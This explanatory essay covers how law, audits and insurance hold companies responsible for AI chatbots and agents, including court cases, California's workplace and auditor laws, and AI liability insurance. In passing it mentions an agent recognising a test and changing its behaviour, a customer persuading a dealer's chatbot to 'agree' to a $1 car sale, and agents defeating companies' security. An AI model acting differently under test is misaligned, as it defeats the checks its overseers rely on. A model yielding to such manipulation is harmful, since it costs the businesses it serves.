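A company that uses an AI system generally can't escape responsibility by blaming it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page of the site gave the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

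Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the website against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

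The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but a German court has since reached a similar result. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, posted a false statement on the social network X about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

An AI agent may also agree to a contract on terms that the customer knows are a mistake. In December 2023 a customer persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer did not honour the offer, and no court ruled on it. Nearly every American state has a law under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. But courts often refuse to enforce a contract if one side knew that the other had made a basic mistake about its terms.

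In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to judge whether a party knew of a mistake when both sides trade through software. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not known of any mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2.

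That program followed fixed rules, so its behaviour could be traced to its programmer's choices. An AI agent that negotiates with a supplier may offer a price that nobody at the company considered. A court would then find it harder to say what the company knew. A shop can't rely on the law of mistake to undo every bad deal, so it still needs spending limits.

The company that supplies the AI may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age-discrimination claim. Both rulings were preliminary, and the judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

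A new European directive makes producers liable, even without negligence, for defects that cause injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A firm therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that an AI agent wrote the faulty code. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a night of wrong prices at an online shop.

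### Decisions about workers

Employees depend on their employer more than customers depend on a shop, and lawmakers have done more to keep humans involved in decisions about employees than in decisions about customers.

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Limits decisions made by automated means alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects | May 2018 |
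| EU platform work directive | A person must decide whether to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, such as a delivery rider | 2 December 2026, the deadline for national laws |
| California's SB 947 | A person must corroborate dismissals and discipline based mainly on an automated system | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for employment | Trained people must oversee systems used for hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions | 2 December 2027 |

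The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for employment, which were due to apply in August 2026. The rules require an employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer must design the system so that those people can override or stop it and stay alert to automation bias. Awareness of this bias addresses a weakness of human review, but it doesn't give reviewers more time to check the system's work.

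Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. In 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). He said that bill would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025).

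The new law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The worker must receive a written notice that names a contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

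If SB 947 had applied to the dismissal at Andon Market, and the company had relied primarily on Luna's recommendation, a person would have had to look beyond Luna's reasoning, for example at the attendance records, which would have shown the late arrivals that Luna missed. The employee would also have known whom to question.

However, the law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. This is a large gap, because an employer could claim that an AI recommendation was only one factor among several. SB 947 makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

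The civil penalty under SB 947 is only $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $30 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 6%. Courts can also award damages and legal fees, which may be a stronger deterrent. The law does not require human review of decisions about hiring, pay and shifts, but it forbids employers from using an automated system to break existing employment or civil rights laws.

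### Whether an outside auditor can be believed

Lawsuits and dismissal reviews deal with one case at a time. An auditor can examine how a company uses its AI agents before anything goes wrong, and give outsiders a reason to believe claims they can't check themselves.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of how often the kitchen shop's agent gets refunds wrong would count only if a state law required controls on refunds.

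A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher, state-approved status. Neither law requires companies to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them an incentive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that if someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Courts have not yet decided how much an audit should help.

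Newsom sped up both laws with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. The order sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also used the order to ask experts whether the state should place auditors inside leading AI companies.

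Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to adopt their own safety frameworks for advanced models and has a third party report each year on whether they comply. A Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). The difference matters because a developer can comply fully with an undemanding framework it wrote itself and still release an unsafe model.

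An auditor's report is also worth little if the auditor has a reason to please the company. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a 2013 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent teams took the same measurements for the researchers and found that 59% did.

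The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

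The experiment tested all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an AI auditor charges a company $50,000 a year and can expect four more years of work if it gives a favourable report. A truthful bad report then costs the auditor $200,000. If a regulator rechecks one audit in ten and always detects a false one, the penalty must exceed $2 million to outweigh that loss. If the regulator assigns a new auditor each year, the auditor has no future fees from that company to lose.

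California's rules remove some conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq, auditors can't review their own earlier work or have any financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that an auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. But none of the rules they describe stops a company from choosing and paying its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

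Private certificates have the same problem, because companies pay to be certified and a certifier that fails too many of them will lose business to a more lenient one. This applies even to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. The standard covers matters such as security, reliability and data leaks, and a certified company must have its agent retested at least every three months. This is much more demanding than a one-off inspection, and it suits a product whose underlying model keeps changing.

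AI certification could adapt the Gujarat reforms. Companies would pay into a common fund, the fund would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. This would be harder for agents than for chimneys, because an agent might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The second team would therefore also need to check records of the agent's real work.

### What an insurance premium shows

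An auditor can lose its reputation by approving a bad agent, but an insurer loses its own money. If an insurer expects a loss of *L* with probability *p* in a year, it must charge at least *pL* plus its costs and some profit. An insurer that charges $20,000 to cover a possible loss of $1 million therefore thinks the probability is below 2%. If 40% of the premium goes on costs and profit, the insurer's estimate is 1.2%. Outsiders rarely know that share, so they can work out only the upper limit.

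Some insurers would rather not make such an estimate. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Directors whose policies contain that exclusion might have to pay for their own defence if shareholders accused them of failing to oversee an AI agent, so they would have a strong reason to supervise the agent or not use it.

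Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. If the standard were 95% accuracy and a chatbot fell to 85%, the policy could pay. But it might not pay for a single wrong answer, like the one Moffatt received, if the chatbot otherwise performed as expected. AIUC offers insurance linked to its certificate, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced cover of this kind in early 2026.

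A certifier that pays part of the claims has a reason to test agents honestly, which an ordinary auditor lacks. This incentive is much weaker if the certifier only earns a commission and another insurer pays the claims. A buyer deciding how far to trust the certificate should therefore ask who loses money when a certified agent fails.

The price of a policy is still a poor guide to an agent's reliability, because insurers have seen few claims. Suppose an insurer has covered 299 similar companies for a year without a claim. By the failure-free formula, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of such companies will have a claim each year. If each claim is for $1 million, the average cost could be anything from almost nothing to $10,000 per company a year. The insurer has to use its judgement to choose a figure in that range, and a new insurer may also set its price low to win customers.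 By the time an insurer has more data, many of its customers will be using different models.

Insurers also worry about many claims at once. If 1,000 shops each pay $20,000 a year, the insurer collects $20 million. If failures are independent and each shop has a 1.2% annual risk of a $1 million claim, the insurer can expect about 12 claims a year, or $12 million. But if the shops all use the same model, one fault could affect all of them and lead to $1 billion in claims. The insurer can limit its total payments or exclude faults in a shared model, but the shops would then lack cover for one of their worst risks. A low premium may only mean that the policy excludes the failures most likely to happen.

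Insurers could eventually supply some of the data missing from incident reports, since they know how many companies they cover and how many make a claim. Their records would omit losses too small to claim and harm to people who never complained. Differences between premiums may be useful sooner than the premiums themselves. If an insurer charges a shop $20,000 a year when its agent can pay any refund and $8,000 when the payment system blocks refunds above $200, the shop learns that the insurer values the cap at about $12,000 a year.
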